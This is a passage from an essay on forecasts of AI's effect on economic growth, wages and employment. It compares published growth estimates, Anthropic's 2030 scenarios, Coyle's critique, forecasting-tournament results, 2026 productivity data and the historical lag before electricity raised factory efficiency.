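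Todd also reports that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The same forecasters were wrong about the technology, sometimes by decades. Kahn and Wiener, by contrast, were right about computers but too optimistic about American incomes. In both cases, forecasts of what machines could do were a bad guide to income.

### Fourteen forecasts of growth

In October 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham began collecting published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. The longer version of his list, in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025), has 14 entries. Twelve are below three percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

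The low estimates mostly use one short formula, in which the gain in productivity equals the share of the economy's work that AI affects multiplied by the cost it saves on that work. Acemoglu assumed in 2024 that AI could help with 20% of American tasks, that companies would find this profitable for 23% of those within ten years, and that it would cut labour costs on them by 27%. Labour is about 57% of total costs, so

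0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 = 0.7%

over ten years, or 0.07% a year. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make cognitive workers 30% more productive and that they do 60% of the economy's work. That makes 18%, about 25 times as much. A factor of 13 comes from how much work AI affects, and only a factor of two from how much it saves.

Acemoglu's figure was probably too low. He took the 23% from a study of computer vision rather than the language models people now use, and AI has improved far more since 2024 than most people expected. He still doubts that companies can use AI so widely. He told Fortune (2026) that the systems need "detailed babysitting" and that there is little evidence of wide adoption outside programming.

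The two very high figures come from models in which machines eventually do nearly all tasks. Korinek and Donghyun Suh got growth of about 18% a year by assuming full automation within twenty years, and wages in that scenario fell by about 85%. Korinek also helped write one of the modest forecasts. Ege Erdil led the work on the model that produced 30%, but says he doesn't expect that rate in the United States over the next ten years. Many of the numbers on Cunningham's list follow from assumptions that the forecasters themselves may not hold.

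### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of advanced AI. He, Jones and three others built a model that makes the assumptions easy to compare. Their paper, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
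| Share of those tasks on which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on tasks where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous 12 months | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in office and professional work, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other work | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Total income of workers | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
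| Total income of owners of capital | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The growth rates are for a single year. Even in the extreme scenario, growth averages about 7% a year from 2024 to 2030, because nearly all the acceleration comes after 2027. The model leaves out robots and some of the feedback between research and automation, so it can't produce the kind of explosion Davidson describes. Faster research adds less than 1% to productivity by 2030 in all three scenarios.

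The row for workers' total income is the most striking for the distribution claim. In the extreme scenario, the country is a third richer than it would have been without AI, but workers as a group receive almost none of the extra income. The return on capital rises because companies can't build data centres and machines fast enough to meet demand. In the long run, Korinek and colleagues expect more capital to bring the return back down and wages to rise. This is close to Allen's explanation of the pause in British wage growth, which lasted about sixty years. The scenario has different losers from the British case, with office workers taking pay cuts while electricians and builders gain the most.

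The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers were close to the substantial scenario. About 30% expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suited it, while 49% expected it to cut the time by at least half.

### Coyle's reply

Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, responded to such forecasts in *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’*, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy on 3 December 2026. She objects that researchers studying AI concentrate on how much more people could produce and rarely ask what the extra output would be for. By her definition, growth comes from meeting needs that people have and value, and a need stops contributing to growth once technology has met it.

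Her examples are printing and electricity. A fifteenth-century scribe who took two years to copy a manuscript could have seen Gutenberg's press and predicted that printing would become the main source of economic growth. Printing changed Europe profoundly, but it is now about 0.5% of British GDP. Electricity generation is about 2%. If AI makes much cognitive work abundant and cheap, she expects that work to shrink as a share of the economy too, while other things, especially human relationships and trust, become relatively more valuable.

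An industry's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its own growth rate. An industry with 2% of GDP that grows by 50% a year contributes one percentage point. If its prices fall so fast that its share drops to 0.5%, the same growth contributes a quarter of a point. This arithmetic underlies Coyle's examples and also applies to Jones's transistors.

This argument is weaker against the extreme forecasts. Printing replaced one kind of work, and electricity generation is only the first step in using electricity. If machines could also look after patients, repair houses and build the things people turned to next, there would be fewer kinds of work left for spending to shift to. Coyle would answer that people will still want other people, and she may well be right, but that is a prediction about taste. Her comparison with China's quarter-century of growth is also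 too favorable to the extreme scenario, since China grew at well under 15% a year and Korinek and colleagues project that rate for only one year.

### Why debate has changed so few minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts. One question was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. According to Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the median expert initially gave this a 25% chance and the median superforecaster 5%. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasons and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the experts' median was still 25%, while the superforecasters' had fallen to 2.5%.

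The institute then asked 22 people who disagreed about AI to spend 20 to 80 hours each over two months learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction. Their forecasts didn't converge either.

The sceptic who wrote the Asterisk essay has argued about explosive growth for years and thinks the two sides disagree because the arguments on both are weak. People therefore rely on their priors, meaning how likely they thought explosive growth was before hearing the arguments. These priors come from a lifetime of evidence, nearly all of it unrelated to AI. One of the essay's examples is Jones and Tonetti's model, which produces an explosion under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so each side can read it as support for its own view.

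Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if explosive growth is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not).

A probability of 2.5% is odds of 1 to 39, and 25% is odds of 1 to 3. To bring a superforecaster to the experts' view, an argument would have to be 13 times as likely to appear in a world heading for explosive growth as in one that isn't, and few arguments are. If both groups thought the mathematical results of 2026 were four times as likely in such a world, the superforecaster would go from 2.5% to 9%, and the expert from 25% to 57%. The gap between them would grow from 22.5 to about 48 percentage points.

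The historical record should shape the prior, but it supports a wide range of estimates. The two past jumps in world growth suggest that the chance of another by 2100 is about 1% if we count in years, or about a third if we count in doublings of output. Both groups' answers fall within that range, so history alone is not grounds for calling either 2.5% or 25% absurd.

If we spread the experts' 25% evenly over the years to 2100, the chance of such a year between 2027 and 2033 is only about 2.5%. Their answer is therefore compatible with Moll and Imas's bet that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Many AI researchers would put more of the chance in the near future, but they need evidence specific to AI for that, because the record of the past two centuries gives no reason to favour the next ten years over any other ten.

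In an earlier debate, Asterisk Magazine's *The Great Inflection?*, Tamay Besiroglu put an 80% chance on AI matching human abilities this century and a 65% chance on explosive growth once AI automated most tasks. Together those imply roughly even odds of explosive growth, which he defined as growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. That is a much stricter standard than the tournament's single year, yet Besiroglu, who has thought hard about the question, gave it an implied probability more than ten times the median superforecaster's.

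### The economy in 2026

Economic growth so far looks ordinary. American GDP grew by between 2% and 3% in each year from 2023 to 2025. Chinese growth was 5.2% in 2023 and 5.0% in both 2024 and 2025, as Liang Jie notes in his essay *谁想体验一把集体失业？* (roughly, "Who wants to try mass unemployment?", 2026). He recalls a guest on a podcast in early 2023 saying that AI might matter as much as the smartphone, the steam engine or fire. The growth figures so far are consistent with the smartphone comparison.

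Some of America's growth came from building AI. The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and were on course to spend about twice that in 2026. The increase alone is over 1% of GDP, although much of it went on imported chips, which don't count towards American output. Such spending raises GDP even if the data centres never make anyone more productive.

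Output per hour, a better measure, grew by about 2% a year in the United States between the end of 2019 and the end of 2025, up from about 1.5% in the fifteen years before. Productivity growth varies so much from year to year that a six-year average has a standard error of about 0.7 points, which is larger than the increase, so the increase could be chance or the start of a lasting acceleration. It would take more than 45 years of data for an increase of this size to reach twice its standard error. A rise to 5% a year would be clear within a few years.

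Surveys of companies provide more direct evidence. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and that this share had stopped rising. Storm's *Russell's Teapot*, which is very hostile to the AI industry, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in four countries by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues. About 80% of the firms reported no effect from AI on employment or productivity over the past three years. The same firms expected AI to raise their productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percentage point a year, which would fit the modest scenario.

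In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI, or about 5,000 a month. US employers normally lay off around 1.7 million people a month. These figures don't look like the start of the job losses Amodei described, but the period his warning covers runs until 2030.

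The evidence on young workers is mixed. Anthropic (2026) cites research showing weaker employment growth among entry-level workers in the American occupations most exposed to AI. But *The AI Economy Is Booming, but Who's Actually Creating Value?* (Solis, 2026) describes a Financial Times study of nearly 22,000 American companies, in which those that invested most in AI increased their white-collar staff by 10.2% and their entry-level staff by 12%. Both findings can be true because the first compares occupations and the second compares companies. Growing companies have more money to spend on AI and hire more people anyway, so the Financial Times study doesn't show that AI created the jobs. Some of the exposed occupations, such as programming, had hired unusually fast during the pandemic, which may explain part of their weaker growth.

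### Whether the gains are only late

People who expect a boom can point out that electricity's effects were also delayed. The economic historian Paul David studied that delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), at a time when people were puzzled by Solow's remark about computers and productivity. Edison's first power stations opened in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories.

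In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to every machine. The machines had to stand near the shafts, the building needed several strong floors to keep the shafts short, and all the shafts turned even when only one machine was working. The first factories to electrify often replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The big gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, because managers could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use light single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. These changes usually required a new factory, which made little sense to build while the old one was still profitable.

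By about 1920, electric motors supplied more than half of factory power. Over the next decade, American manufacturing's efficiency in using labour and capital grew by about 5% a year, after hardly growing in the decade before. David attributed around half of the acceleration to electric motors.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the same lesson to AI in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish between advances in AI methods, the products that companies build with them, and the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because this last step limits the pace. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress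 that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They could accept every mathematical result of 2026 without changing their forecast.

The starting figures in the Anthropic model also suggest that people use little AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of workers' tasks and that people used it on about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. Multiplying that share by labour's 60% share of income and a gain of 35% to 57% per task gives an increase in GDP of roughly 0.3% to 0.5%, which is too small to find in the national accounts. The model's three scenarios are the same up to mid-2026, so ordinary growth so far is almost no evidence for one over another, though it does count against forecasts of a boom by now. In Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026), Korinek said that AI which "can do amazing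 things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

AI is already spreading faster than electricity did. About 18% of American firms used it in late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took more than twenty years to reach a similar share of factory power. Unlike a dynamo, AI may also be able to do some of the reorganising itself, because an AI agent can rewrite a company's software and procedures. This ability is the best reason to think the delay will be shorter than forty years, though firms that have adopted AI still use it for few tasks.

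However, the comparison with electricity implies a much smaller gain than people who use it tend to suppose. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the American economy in the 1920s, so efficiency growth of 5% a year in manufacturing added about 1.3 percentage points to national growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose forecast is on Cunningham's list, estimate that AI would also add 1.3 points a year if it matched electricity's effect in Europe in that decade, and 0.8 if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s. An extra 1.3 points a year for ten years would make people about 14% richer than they would otherwise be. That would be a very good decade, but far short of the abundance described in the essays. A longer wait for the gain would not make it any larger.

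Moll and Imas doubt that capability is what limits growth. They expect the explosion in capabilities to continue but still think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They argue that such growth would require automation to reach the whole economy quickly, and people to keep spending heavily on the things it had made cheap instead of on care, land or other goods that still needed people or scarce materials. There would also have to be buyers for all the output, and companies would have to expect them before investing. Moll and Imas consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline and call even that massive, since 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years. Thornhill's *Who's right about AI* reports a far lower central case from a Dallas Federal Reserve study, 2.1% growth per person for ten years.

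Both readings are open to doubt, because test scores may not measure the capability that employers need. Acemoglu's complaint about babysitting is about reliability. A system that proves theorems but makes a serious mistake in one invoice out of fifty still needs a person to check every invoice, which removes most of the saving. If unreliability is the main obstacle, further progress in AI could bring gains suddenly, without a long reorganisation. The flat share of companies reporting higher profits fits this explanation about as well as the other two.

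The explanations should become easier to tell apart as people use AI for more of their work. If employers are slow to reorganise, productivity should rise faster at firms that have rebuilt their operations around AI than at other firms, and national productivity should follow some years later. If unreliable systems are the problem, gains should appear soon after error rates fall, even in firms that have changed little else. If spending moves to things AI can't provide, national growth would still be near 2% even if AI did a third of all office work by 2030.
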